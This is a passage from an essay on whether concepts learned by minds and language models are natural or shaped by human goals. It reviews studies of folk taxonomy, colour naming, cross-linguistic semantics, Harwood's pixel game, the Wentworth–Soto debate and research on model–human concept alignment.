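The oak counts as more like the beech only if someone gives some predicates more weight than others. If "oak or beech" counts five times as much as any other predicate, the oak and the beech score 6 and the other pairs still score 2. The theorem doesn't determine where the weights come from, so a supporter of premise 3 can say they come from human interests.

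Someone who believes in natural latents can reply that these categories come from prediction. Suppose a listener knows only that an object is a quonk, meaning a tree or a teapot. Seeing one part would still tell the listener a lot about the others, because bark implies leaves and a spout implies a handle. The mediation condition requires the parts to be independent of one another once the category is known, so "quonk" fails it badly. "Tree" also fails, because an acorn implies a lobed leaf, but less badly, because many parts of oaks and beeches are much alike. "Oak" does better than either, and this ranking is the same whatever the listener wants the object for.

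Wentworth and Lorell tested part of this idea in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*. They ran a standard clustering program twice, from different starting points, on four measurements of each of about 150 irises. Their theory implied that if both runs made the same predictions about new flowers, knowing the cluster labels from one run should leave at most about 0.44 bits of uncertainty about the labels from the other. The actual uncertainty was 0.22 bits, out of about 1.57, so the two runs had found nearly the same groups.

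But both runs used the same four measurements, which a person had chosen. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that a full account would have to explain why two minds pick out the same features. Wentworth is usually willing to assume that different minds at least agree on which things are near one another in space and time. That assumption is also a way of weighting predicates, so the theorem still applies. But this weighting depends much less on human interests, since the parts of an oak stay close together whatever a creature eats.

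### Names for plants and animals

Species are probably the best example of everyday categories that follow the world rather than human needs. Species living in the same place rarely interbreed, which leaves real gaps between them. The biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished 137 bird species in one part of New Guinea and reported that local people had 136 names for them.

The anthropologist Brent Berlin and his colleagues studied how Tzeltal Maya speakers in Mexico classify plants. They recorded 471 basic groups, and about three in five matched a single botanical species. Berlin concluded that people everywhere notice the same gaps in nature, and pointed out that they name many plants they have no use for. The anthropologist Scott Atran and his colleagues asked Itza' Maya people in Guatemala and students in Michigan to sort the mammals of their own regions. Both groups' arrangements resembled the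 scientific one. Atran attributes such agreement partly to an inborn human way of thinking about living things, so the agreement could also reflect a shared human bias.

Eugene Hunn, who also worked with Tzeltal speakers, objected that Berlin's account neglected usefulness. Tzeltal speakers lump most butterflies together but distinguish many kinds of caterpillar, some of which they eat and some of which damage their crops. Butterflies differ in appearance at least as much as caterpillars do, and every butterfly develops from a caterpillar, so nature alone can hardly explain the difference in naming.

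Berlin's and Hunn's positions can be combined. Needs can influence which living things people name, while natural breaks between kinds influence where one name stops and the next begins. If so, people with different needs would differ more often in which living things they name than in how they group them.

Medin, Lynch, Coley and Atran tested the influence of needs more directly in *Categorization and Reasoning among Tree Experts* (1997). They asked taxonomists, park maintenance workers and landscapers to sort trees into groups. Unlike the taxonomists and maintenance workers, the landscapers grouped trees largely by their uses in planting. But they did not rely on those groups when they judged which trees would share a new property, such as a disease. They had learned an additional way to sort trees through their work and could still sort them as botanists do.

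### Colour words

Colours blend into one another without gaps like those between species, so needs might have more influence on colour words. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, treat a set of colour words as a compromise between simplicity and accuracy. For each language, they calculate

F = I(M; W) − β · I(W; U)

M is what a speaker has in mind, modelled as a small, blurred region of similar colours. W is the word the speaker chooses, and U is the colour the listener is trying to identify. The first term measures how complex the vocabulary is, and the second measures how much information a word gives the listener about the colour. β sets how much weight accuracy gets, and the best vocabulary for a given β has the lowest F. When β is 1 or less, one word covering all colours does as well as any other vocabulary. As β rises,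 the best vocabulary divides the colours into more categories.

The researchers compared these ideal vocabularies with the names that speakers of English and of 110 languages from non-industrial societies had given to 330 coloured chips. All the languages came close to the theoretical limit, with β averaging about 1.03. They also made 39 altered versions of each language by shifting its categories around the range of hues. In 93% of languages, the real categories achieved a better compromise than every altered version.

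The formula accounts for human interests by giving each colour a probability, p(m), which represents how often people need to talk about it. Both terms of the formula are averages weighted by p(m). For people who often judged the ripeness of fruit, an extra word for reds would therefore improve average accuracy more than an extra word for blues.

Nobody had recorded how often people in 110 societies needed to mention each colour, so Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated this frequency, p(m), from the colour words themselves and used one average for all the languages. They checked the results on languages they had left out of the estimate. When they assumed that people needed every colour equally often, the average inefficiency rose from 0.18 to 0.24, and the mismatch between the predicted and actual categories rose from 0.18 to 0.39, where zero would be a perfect match. Needs therefore seem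 to affect where the boundaries fall more than whether a vocabulary is efficient. However, an estimate based on colour words could also absorb other errors in the model, and a single average hides differences between societies. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, note that the estimates for individual languages varied.

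The effects of human needs are also easy to confuse with those of human perception. Gibson and colleagues argued in 2017 that languages describe warm colours more precisely than cool ones because the objects people talk about tend to be warm-coloured. In *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) created artificial vocabularies by grouping colours only by how similar they look to people. Those vocabularies also described warm colours more precisely, so perception may be enough to explain the difference. But the real and artificial vocabularies were best suited to different needs, which suggests that needs have some influence of their own.

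An efficient colour vocabulary may not require human speakers. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (2021), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues trained neural networks to play a game in which they had to tell colours apart by communicating. The networks developed vocabularies that balanced accuracy and complexity much as human languages do. According to *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023), their categories partly differed from human ones, although networks in a later experiment developed categories that were both efficient and similar to human ones. Evidently more than one set of categories can be efficient, so efficiency alone can't explain why people have the ones they do.

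Individual speakers of a language can also have very different colour vocabularies. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* reports on the Hadza, a people of Tanzania, many of whom live by hunting and gathering. The average participant named only about half of 23 coloured tiles, and each tile received about eight different names across the group. Yet when a participant used one name for a set of tiles, 74% of the time the whole set fell within a single colour category common to the world's languages. Small sets are less likely to cross a category boundary, so this figure is less impressive than it looks. Still, the participants seem to have differed from speakers of other languages more by leaving colours unnamed than by dividing them differently.

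### Everyday words in 41 languages

In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) compared 1,010 everyday meanings across 41 languages. They used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to words based on the contexts in which they appear, in this case on Wikipedia. To compare "beautiful" with the French "beau", for example, they took the English words whose embeddings were closest to that of "beautiful", translated them into French, and checked whether the translations were similarly close to "beau". They then did the same starting from "beau".

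The score is a correlation, so 1 would mean that the two words have the same pattern of neighbours. When the researchers compared English words across two collections of English text, the average score was only 0.53. The scores between languages were as follows.

| Meaning | Average alignment |
|---|---:|
| Numbers, times and close relatives | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| Food | 0.42 |
| Wind | 0.38 |
| Dog | 0.37 |
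| Sad | 0.32 |
| Water | 0.28 |
| Move | 0.14 |
| Feather | 0.12 |
| Branch | 0.12 |

Concreteness made no significant difference to how well words aligned across languages, although we might expect words for physical things to align best if the world supplied the categories. Languages aligned better when their speakers had similar cultures, even after the researchers allowed for distance and shared history. Societies that get their food in similar ways tended to have more similar words for food and drink, animals, and farming and plants, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.30.

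These results support premise 3 less than they seem to, because the method measures what people write about feathers, not which objects they call feathers. Two languages could have words for "feather" that cover the same objects and still get a low score if one group of speakers mentioned feathers mainly when writing about hats and the other when writing about arrows. Some of the misalignment could therefore come from what people choose to report, which is premise 1. The scores do reflect meaning to some extent, since they correlated at 0.33 with people's ratings of how similar Dutch and English translations were.

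High scores are also ambiguous. The twelve-month calendar and counting in tens are human inventions, and societies that adopt them will use words such as "month" and "ten" in much the same ways. Some languages keep traces of other counting systems. The French for 80, for example, is literally "four twenties". For numbers of 50 or more, alignment was lower between languages that build the number differently. Kinship words may align well for another reason, because a few distinctions, such as sex and generation, organise most of them.

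Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, disagree with Thompson and colleagues about concreteness. They compared a random sample of 10,000 words in 35 languages and measured the distances between all the words, not just each word's 100 closest neighbours. By this measure, concrete words were more alike across languages than abstract ones. They found the same pattern in English essays by 38,500 people with different native languages.

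They also found that languages agree more about relations within a cluster of words, such as how close "sun" is to "earth", than about relations between clusters, such as how close astronomy is to religion. We would roughly expect this if the world had more influence on which things belong together, and culture had more influence on what they remind people of.

### Differences between individuals

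People who share a language and a country also differ in which things they judge to be similar. Marti and colleagues asked 1,799 people in the United States to judge similarities between animals or between politicians. Each participant had one target, such as a finch, and repeatedly chose which of two others was more like it. Participants saw each of 36 pairs twice and gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, but two participants chosen at random agreed only about half the time.

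The researchers then used a statistical model to group participants who gave similar answers, allowing for inconsistency in each person's answers. They found between 5 and 13 versions of each animal concept, and between 9 and 19 for each politician. The chance that two random people had the same version ranged from about 14% to 70% for animals and from 13% to 33% for politicians. Participants were mostly unaware of these differences, and tended to expect about two-thirds of other people to agree with them, even when hardly anyone did.

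The variation may reflect differences in how people judge similarity more than differences in their categories. A penguin is more like a chicken than a whale in its ancestry, but more like a whale in where it finds food. Which one it resembles more overall depends on how much weight a person gives each feature, as the ugly duckling theorem implies. Two people could weight the features differently and still agree about which birds are penguins. In a second experiment, most participants agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

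### Which words agree across cultures

The evidence suggests that societies agree most closely on where one local species ends and another begins, although they differ in which species they name. Languages also tend to divide colours in similar places, but some have many more colour categories than others. Words for numbers, times and close relatives have similar uses in many languages, partly because societies have adopted the same conventions. People agree less on what they associate with things, on abstract words in general, and on how similar things are overall. They can also agree on what a word like "weed" means and still disagree about which plants are weeds.

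Rival categories seem less common than gaps and differences in emphasis, and people can often use both categories, as landscapers and botanists who cook do. This counts against a version of premise 3 in which different needs lead to untranslatable concepts. But everyone in these studies had a human body and needed to eat, so their needs covered only a small part of the range that premise 3 is about.

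Why people agree on a concept is a better guide to whether minds outside that range would share it than how widespread the agreement is. Oaks and beeches are distinct because they don't interbreed, which would be true even without people, so another mind that studied trees would have reason to distinguish them. Agreement about colours is a poorer guide to other minds because it depends partly on human eyes.

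## Whether writers with many aims remove the dependence on goals

A corpus contains writing by people with different aims, such as sailors, tax lawyers and beekeepers. If each writer's aims favour some concepts over others, a model trained on all of their writing might learn concepts that don't depend on any particular writer's aims. That would weaken premise 3, at least for concepts learned from text. Whether this happens depends on how strongly concepts depend on aims, which Wentworth and his critics dispute.

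### The pixel game

Alfred Harwood, in *Abstractions are not Natural*, argues that when minds converge on the same abstractions, they do so almost entirely because they are alike, for example in their senses, surroundings, memory limits or goals. To isolate the effect of goals, he describes a game with two players who differ only in what they want.

The game takes place on a 6 by 6 grid of pixels, each black or white. A player sees the whole grid and can only move a cursor one square at a time or flip the colour of the pixel under it. After a million steps the player gets a score, and the game restarts with random colours and the cursor in the top left corner.

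Player A gets a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. A program could play perfectly by storing a separate instruction for each of the 36 pixels, and it would have no concept of a top half. But if memory is scarce, it does better to store one rule for each half, which requires grouping the pixels.

Player B has the same view of the grid and the same small memory, but gets a point for every white pixel on the outer rim and every black pixel in the inner 4-by-4 square. Harwood expects A to form concepts of the two halves, and B to form concepts of the rim and the inner square. Neither player's concepts would be useful to the other. This is a thought experiment, but the result he expects is very plausible.

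The game is less convincing as an argument about the real world. Its colours start out random, so one pixel's colour gives no information about another's. The natural abstraction hypothesis concerns worlds in which some parts do carry information about others, as bark does about leaves. On this grid, the scores are almost the only reason to group pixels. The players do all need to know which squares are next to each other to move around, and that shared knowledge doesn't come from the scores.

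One commenter on Harwood's post makes a similar objection and then modifies the game so that both players use the same board. Each player's goal then becomes part of the other's surroundings, so player A would have to learn about the rim to predict which pixels B will flip.

### One particle in a gas

Martín Soto, an AI alignment researcher, raised the same issue with Wentworth, using the example of a gas. He suggested that pressure is a useful concept because people care about large-scale patterns, and that someone who cared only about the exact position of one particle would have no use for it.

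Wentworth disagreed. Suppose this person measures the gas now and wants to predict where the particle will be later. The particle's later position is part of the later state of the gas, and pressure, temperature and volume summarise nearly everything in the measurements that is relevant to that state. They are therefore still the right summary for this purpose, even though they are very little help in predicting where the particle will be.

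The reason, as *The Plan* points out in its 2025 update, is that even a superintelligence would start with some uncertainty about the molecules' velocities, and every collision multiplies it. If each collision made the error ten times larger, someone who knew a molecule's direction to 15 decimal places would lose track of it after about 15 collisions. In ordinary air, that many collisions take a few billionths of a second.

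Soto replied that pressure and the particle's position divide up the possible states of the gas in unrelated ways, so tracking the pressure wouldn't help anyone find the particle. Wentworth answered that observers can't freely choose which divisions to track, because their observations determine which states they can tell apart, and they can choose only how much of that information to throw away.

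Soto conceded that people who want to track something their observations can't reveal will fail, so a strange goal doesn't guarantee a workable strange concept. Wentworth conceded that natural abstractions depend on what an observer can sense, and that they may also depend on goals if we define them as summaries for predicting one particular thing rather than everything the observer can track.

Wentworth's reply works because nobody can predict where a molecule will be in an hour, so it does not extend to aims that people can achieve. Player B can get a white rim, and gardeners can keep track of which plants they don't want, so "rim" and "weed" are workable concepts even though they depend on someone's aims.

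### Goals that require general ability

Very different aims can still require the same predictions, as the example of the cook and the soup suggested. Jenner and colleagues make the same point with a mouse that needs to know where a cat is, but not how each of its hairs moves. (A flea looking for somewhere to land might care more about the hairs.)

Soto asked Wentworth why he wasn't worried that an AI might develop a goal about some pattern of molecules and reshape its concepts to suit. Wentworth replied that general intelligence is useful for some goals. He imagined a board game in which the players don't find out how to win until late in the game. Until then, they should gather resources and information and build general-purpose tools, since these will probably be useful whatever the winning condition turns out to be. With goals of this kind, a mind does better if it learns many abstractions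 in advance and can pick up others when it needs them.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove something similar about an agent in a world with a fixed list of states. Each action leads from one state to others with certain probabilities. The agent can pursue any goal that consists of up to n steps, or a choice between several such sequences, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Richens and colleagues show that anyone who could observe its choices could work out each probability, P, with an error of at most

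√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The method offers the agent a choice between two goals. For example, a robot might have to choose between making a sticky door open on at most 40 of its next 100 pushes and making it open on more than 40. It will tend to choose whichever is more likely. If we repeat the choice with other numbers in place of 40, the number at which the robot switches shows roughly how often it expects the door to open. For a door that opens half the time and a δ of 0.1, the error in this estimate is at most about 0.07 when n is 100 and about 0.02 when n is 1,000.

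This result requires long-term goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that the choices of an agent that cares only about the next step need not reveal anything useful about the probabilities. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the main result to agents that act partly at random or can't observe everything, and shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough.

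These theorems support Wentworth's claim that wide competence requires knowledge that isn't tied to one goal. But they take the list of states as given, so they don't show how an agent would group those states. A player that could produce any pattern on the pixel grid would have to know what every flip does, but it could know that without having a concept of the top half or the rim.

### A discrete set of abstractions

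In his replies to Harwood, Wentworth also claims that each environment has a specific, discrete set of natural abstractions. People on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, but he expects any two people who do have one to share the same underlying concept rather than have slightly different ones, even if they define the word differently or one of them distinguishes more kinds of snow.

On this view, a weak or specialised mind uses only some of the natural abstractions. Two such minds are more likely to use the same ones if they have similar senses and goals. A mind could avoid natural abstractions altogether, for instance by simulating every particle, but this would take an enormous amount of computing. It could also use categories that don't fit the world, but its predictions would be worse. Wentworth thinks a mind has to use natural abstractions to reason correctly without a lot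 of computing.

Harwood offers to take any abstraction and design a mind that lacks it. Wentworth can accept nearly all such minds by saying they are too weak or too specialised to need the abstraction, which makes his hypothesis harder to test. But if abstractions are discrete, the hypothesis can also be tested on weak minds. They should lack some of one another's concepts, but they should not have a continuous range of slightly different ones. Evidence from human vocabularies fits this prediction fairly well for species and less well for colours.

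The size of the set also matters. If two minds each use 500 abstractions chosen at random from a set of 1,000, they will share about 250. If the set contains a million, they will most likely share none. Discreteness alone would therefore not give an AI and a person much in common. Wentworth does not expect minds to choose at random, though, because some abstractions are relevant to far more goals than others.

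### Honeybees and infrared light

Harwood's best example from nature is the honeybee. Bees dance to show other bees where flowers are, and he credits them with a concept of the dance for nectar about 40 metres away. People don't acquire this concept just by living near bees. Researchers had to study the dances for years, which they did because they wanted to understand bees. Harwood argues that it is misleading to say minds naturally converge if they share concepts only when one sets out to learn the other's.

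The example combines a signal with what the signal conveys. The dance is peculiar to bees, much as the word "beech" is to English, but it conveys roughly how far away food is and in which direction, and people had both concepts before anyone studied bees. A commenter makes the same distinction, noting that the metre is a human invention but distance is not. The commenter also suggests, without much confidence, that the dances may depend on how much effort a flight takes. In that case the bees would be tracking how tiring a journey is for a bee, a concept that people can easily understand but seldom need.

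Wentworth's own example is infrared light, which people can't see. In 1800, the astronomer William Herschel found that a thermometer warmed up when he held it just beyond the red end of a spectrum. People now use infrared in remote controls, night-vision cameras and telescopes. Wentworth concludes that minds with different senses can still arrive at the same abstractions, although the more their senses differ, the more capable they have to be. An animal that sees infrared could have had the concept long before we did.

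Both examples suggest that capable minds can learn concepts that their bodies and everyday needs didn't give them. But people can only cite concepts they eventually acquired, not any natural abstractions that human curiosity and instruments have never reached, so the known cases probably make people look more general than they are.

The examples also show why a corpus can contain more than everyday human interests would suggest. Few people have needed to read a bee's dance, but some of those who worked it out wrote about it, and a language model can learn from that text. A model trained only on text from before 1800 would have at most hints of infrared to learn from, such as remarks about feeling the heat of a fire from across a room.

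### What the players' writing would preserve

Harwood's game doesn't involve writing, but a simple extension, which is not part of his argument, illustrates what a mixture of aims can and can't do. Suppose players write about their games, and a reader who has never seen the grid learns about it from their posts. Player A reports which pixels are in the top half and which are in the bottom half. Player B reports which are on the rim and which are inside it. They use the same coordinates, so the reader can combine their reports.

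A reader of both players' posts can distinguish four regions, because each half of the grid contains part of the rim and part of the inner square. Neither player needed a concept of "the part of the rim in the top half". If a third player scores the left and right halves differently and writes about it, a reader of all three can distinguish eight regions.

| Players who write | Regions the reader can distinguish | Pixels in each region |
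|---|---:|---|
| A | 2 | 18, 18 |
| B | 2 | 20, 16 |
| A and B | 4 | 10, 8, 10, 8 |
| A, B and the left-right player | 8 | 5, 4, 5, 4, 5, 4, 5, 4 |

A fourth player might want the grid to look like a chessboard. Each of the eight regions contains squares this player wants black and squares it wants white, so a reader who knows only a square's region can't tell which color it should be. More posts from the other three players would not help. An aim that none of the writers held adds no division to the text, although a reader may still be able to work the division out. Here, a reader could do so by adding each square's row and column numbers and checking whether the total is odd or even, but the text would give no particular reason to try this.

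Some aims that nobody held are easier to serve. Suppose a new player wants the top part of the rim and the bottom part of the inner square to be black, and everything else white. The four regions from A and B already separate these pixels. Those regions can divide the grid into two groups in seven ways, although the players used only two. Seven is still a tiny share of the roughly 34 billion ways to divide 36 pixels into two groups.

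Mixing aims can also go too far. Six well-chosen two-way divisions are enough to give each of the 36 pixels its own label. A reader with all six could serve any player, but would again have to store an instruction for every pixel. Variety therefore makes a text less likely to leave out a distinction, but it doesn't show which distinctions a mind with limited memory should keep. For a language model, that depends partly on how often each distinction helps it predict text, so common human aims will tend to have more influence than rare ones.

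### How different writers' aims are

The number of writers matters less than how different their aims are. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study the models of the world that an agent uses to plan. They treat two models as equivalent if both give the same results for every way of acting and every way of valuing states that the agent will use. Adding more ways of acting and valuing states leaves fewer adequate models, until only the true one remains. But a new way of valuing states rules out no further models if it is a weighted sum of the old ones.

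Suppose a world has ten states and two possible actions in each. Specifying how the actions lead from state to state takes 180 numbers. If an agent might take either action in any state, five independent ways of valuing the states can leave up to 100 of those numbers undetermined, while ten leave none. A million people whose values were all mixtures of the same five would determine no more of the numbers than five people with those values. Human values are not this tidy, and nobody knows how many independent ones there are, but the example shows why a huge number of writers doesn't guarantee a wide range of aims.

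Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested how task variety affects small language models. The training data identified 5,075 real cities by code number and gave the answers to geometric questions about them, but included no coordinates. The seven tasks included finding the distance between two cities and the area of the triangle formed by three. Models trained on a single task arranged the cities very differently depending on the task. Distance questions produced threads, while questions about angles produced a surface.

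Models trained on two or three tasks were much more alike, even when they had no tasks in common. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, their similarity averaged about 0.85 in most of the layers Park compared. In a model trained on all seven tasks, the main pattern in the representations looked like a map of the world. This is good evidence, at least in a small artificial setting, that learners with different tasks can converge because their tasks depend on the same underlying facts.

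But all seven tasks depended only on where the cities were, so no mixture of them would have taught a model which of two cities had more people. Park's models therefore converged on what their tasks had in common, and human writers' aims may have much in common too.

Park also added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic to the model that had learned all seven tasks. The model could often use the new cities in other tasks if it had learned about them mainly through questions about angles, but if it had learned through questions about distance, it could use them only for distance. Wentworth expects capable minds to pick up new abstractions as they need them, and these models were far too small to test that. But the result shows that a learner can have a good general map and still fail to add new things to it.

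People's aims vary more than Park's tasks. A corpus includes work by specialists in moss, medieval drainage and the feeding habits of fleas. Science and engineering reward people for studying things of no everyday interest, partly because someone may find a use for them later. This resembles Wentworth's board game, in which players prepare before they know how to win. A fact that few people mention can still be recoverable from a large corpus, so one entomologist's writing may be enough to supply a distinction.

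But all these writers have human bodies. They are between about half a metre and two and a half metres tall, live for decades and depend on other people. They see a narrow band of light, and when they build instruments to detect other kinds, they usually convert the results into pictures or numbers that people can understand. Scientists also choose their questions partly by what interests their colleagues and funders. A creature the size of a bacterium, or one that lived for a million years, might care about differences that no human has had a reason to look for.

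A corpus contains some information about aims its writers don't share, because people write about bees, bacteria and one another. An observer who wants to predict a creature's behaviour has a reason to learn what it responds to, as in the version of the pixel game with two players on one board. But this information is limited to the creatures people have studied and the behaviour they have understood.

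The mixture of aims among writers therefore weakens the argument from human authorship most for concepts that depend on a particular job or way of life. A model learns its concept of an oak partly from text by carpenters, pig farmers and botanists, so the interests peculiar to any one of these groups are unlikely to explain it. The mixture is much weaker evidence against an explanation based on interests that all of them share.

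### Averaging over observers

Soto suggested removing the dependence by redefining a natural abstraction as one that is a good summary on average across observers and goals. He thought that choosing the right kind of average would be tricky, and that the definition would be of little use if observers' abstractions differed greatly. He wanted to know how much they converge, and suspected that goal-dependence would not be a serious problem in practice.

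A stricter definition would require the same abstraction to be best for every possible goal. *Natural Abstraction* examines this in a simple model, in which an agent has to compress what it observes into a limited number of signals and then act on the signal alone. A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell implies that one set of signals is at least as good as another for every goal only if the agent could produce the second set from the first by discarding or scrambling information. On the pixel grid, the four regions are at least as good as the two halves for every goal, because a player can always merge regions. But splitting the grid into top and bottom is better than splitting it into left and right only for some goals. In this setting, the only comparison that holds for every goal is that more detail is never worse, which doesn't help in choosing an abstraction.

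Agents with different goals can agree on more if they live in the same world and their actions lead to the same outcomes. Suppose their surroundings have one feature with four equally likely values and another with five. An agent can pursue any outcome by matching its action to either feature. Matching the four-valued feature works 99% of the time, and matching the five-valued one always works. An agent with room for four signals should track the four-valued feature, whatever outcome it wants. With room for five, it should track the five-valued feature instead.

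Knowing one of these features gives no information about the other. So minds with different amounts of memory could have unrelated abstractions, even if each abstraction was the best one for every goal at that memory size. The example is contrived, and *Natural Abstraction* leaves open how often real environments are like this. But the example shows that an average over goals would not be enough, because an observer's capacity can matter too.

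Replacing "every goal" with "most goals" causes another problem. Suppose three observers rank three abstractions from best to worst. One ranks them X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and the last Z, X, Y. Two observers then prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so there is no best abstraction. *Natural Abstraction* finds that such cycles can occur even when the goals are spread symmetrically over the possible outcomes. Averaging how useful each abstraction is to each observer avoids the cycles, but it requires deciding how much weight each observer gets.

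No choice of weights is obviously neutral. If every possible way of scoring the pixel grid counted equally, no grouping of the pixels would be better than another of the same size, much as in the ugly duckling theorem. Giving simpler goals more weight would favour halves and rims over scattered pixels, but which goals are simple depends partly on the language used to describe them. Counting every living creature equally would leave people with almost no influence, since ants alone outnumber them by more than a million to one. Weighting goals by how likely an AI's training is to produce them makes more sense for predicting what it will learn, but nobody knows those probabilities.

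Harwood reports Alex Altair's suggestion that small changes to a mind's goals might make only small changes to its abstractions, so that only an enormously different goal would lead to very different ones. This might avoid the need for an average, and abstractions could then be natural in a precise sense even if some minds lacked them. But it would require a way to measure how different two goals are, which raises much the same difficulty as choosing the weights.

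Another approach starts from what the observers already agree on. According to *condensation and relevance*, the theories of condensation and natural latents are both attempts to show that two agents who agree about a few given variables, such as the readings on scientific instruments, will also share more abstract concepts. This avoids averaging over all possible minds, but somebody still has to choose the instruments.

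A corpus is a kind of average over observers, weighted by how much each one writes and how much of that writing developers keep. People who post every day count for far more than people who rarely write. Bees count only through what people have written about them.

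## What agreement with people and between models shows

Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis cite as evidence that language models seem to share many concepts with people, and that separately trained models seem to share concepts with one another. If training on human-written text would have produced the same agreement even were the hypothesis false, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

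### How much a match can show

If the council washes a street every morning, wet pavement there is almost no evidence that it rained overnight, and it isn't evidence of a dry night either.

An observation favours one explanation over a rival only if it is more likely under that explanation than under the rival. Suppose a language model has a 0.9 probability of matching a human concept if the concept is natural, and a 0.85 probability if it is goal-relative. The probabilities are close because human-written text would teach the model the concept either way. Their ratio is about 1.06, so a match is very weak evidence that the concept is natural. The table compares this case with two others, all with invented numbers.

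| Observation | Probability if natural | Probability if goal-relative | Ratio | Confidence that the concept is natural, starting from 50% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A text-trained model matches people | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 51% |
| A text-trained model doesn't match people | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 40% |
| A learner that inherits little from people matches them | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6.00 | 86% |

Someone who had treated a language model as an independent learner might have raised their confidence that a concept is natural from 50% to 86% after seeing a match. Once they account for people having written the model's training text, they should lower it to 51%. They have no reason to go below 50%, because a match is still slightly more likely if the concept is natural.

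If the model learned all twenty concepts from the same human-written text, twenty matches are closer to one observation repeated twenty times than to twenty separate observations. If the matches were separate observations, their ratios would multiply. Twenty ratios of 1.06 come to about three, which would raise 50% to roughly 76%.

The figure of 0.85 depends on premise 2, that a model inherits the selection in its text. If models learned human concepts from text less reliably, a match would be stronger evidence. For example, if a match with a goal-relative concept had a probability of only 0.45, the ratio would be 2 and a match would raise a probability of 50% to 67%.

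### How closely models match people

In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Chen Shani and colleagues compared language models with data from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s. The data covered 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, and included people's ratings of how typical each item was. The researchers used a clustering program to group the items by the lists of numbers that each model uses to represent their names. The groups matched the human categories better than chance. BERT did as well as many much larger models, so human-like categories don't seem to require a large model.

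Agreement was much weaker within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so a model that agreed would place "robin" closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. In most models, closeness to the category name had little relation to people's typicality ratings. The models' categories also scored better than people's on a measure that favors simple groupings of similar items. Shani and colleagues suggest that people keep less tidy categories because they use them in more varied situations. However, the main comparison used the numbers a model assigns to a word before it processes any context, and later stages may capture typicality better.

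In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025), Changde Du and colleagues instead tested models' choices by asking a text model and a model that accepts images to pick the odd one out of three objects. The study used 1,854 objects, which can form more than a billion sets of three, and collected about 4.7 million answers. The researchers then looked for a small set of dimensions that could predict the choices.

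Du and colleagues settled on 66 dimensions, most of which people could interpret, such as whether something is an animal or food. The similarities between objects resembled those that people perceive, as well as patterns of activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. They describe the models' concepts as similar to human ones in fundamental ways but not identical. The objects in the test came from a collection of things that English speakers can easily name and picture, so the test could show how a model arranges human categories but was unlikely to reveal a category that people have no noun for.

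Qihui Xu and colleagues found that models' agreement with people depends on which aspect of a concept they rate. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (2025), they compared people's and models' ratings of 4,442 words. Some ratings measured qualities such as how pleasant or emotionally exciting a thing is. Others measured how much people experience it through each sense, or act on it with body parts such as the hands and feet. Models agreed with people most on the ratings that didn't involve the senses or movement, less on those involving the senses, and least on those involving movement. Models trained on images as well as text were closer to people on ratings related to vision.

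A loose match with human concepts is compatible with premise 2, which requires only that models inherit the selection in their text. It does count against a stronger version, in which models copy human concepts more or less whole. The gaps that Xu and colleagues found are roughly where we would expect selection in the text to leave them, because people often write about whether flowers are pleasant but seldom describe how they move their fingers to pick one.

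These gaps are also only weak evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis. How much a concept involves the feet depends on having feet, so a supporter of the hypothesis needn't expect other minds to agree about it. How typical a bird seems may also depend on which birds people see. Humans and models agree most often about categories that people write about all the time, such as birds, but agreement about those categories is the least informative.

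### Concepts without a human name

A model might match every human concept a researcher looks for and still have many other concepts. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) call a distinction a xeno-representation if a model uses it but people have no adequate concept for it. A researcher might be able to locate one, measure when it is active and change the model's behaviour by altering it, without being able to explain what it distinguishes.

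Pierucci and colleagues support the possibility with a mathematical argument. All finite descriptions can be put in a numbered list, but the possible properties of an idealised model's internal states are too numerous for any such list, so some properties must lack a description. This conclusion is true but not very informative, because a similar argument would apply to an idealised bucket of water. The argument doesn't show that a trained model uses any of the properties without descriptions, which Pierucci and colleagues treat as an open empirical question.

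Their criticism of current methods is more useful. Many tools for finding concepts inside a model require labelled examples, so somebody has to name the concept first. Suppose a model uses 1,000 concepts, of which 300 have human names. A researcher tests for 100 human concepts and finds 90. The 90% success rate is the share of the tested human concepts that the model has, but only 30% of the model's concepts have human names. Human interests can therefore affect the evidence for a match even after training.

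If researchers found important concepts in language models that people have no names for, that would be evidence against the models simply copying human concepts. It wouldn't by itself show whether those concepts were natural, since some might be abstractions that people had missed and others might be quirks of one model's training. Finding the same unnamed concept in several models would make a quirk less likely, but the models might still share it because they had learned from the same text.

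### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known claim about agreement between models is that they are converging on a shared representation of the world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues at MIT proposed this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) and gave three reasons to expect it. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks should leave models with fewer options. Second, larger models are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. Third, neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, which should keep large models from each settling on a different complicated one.

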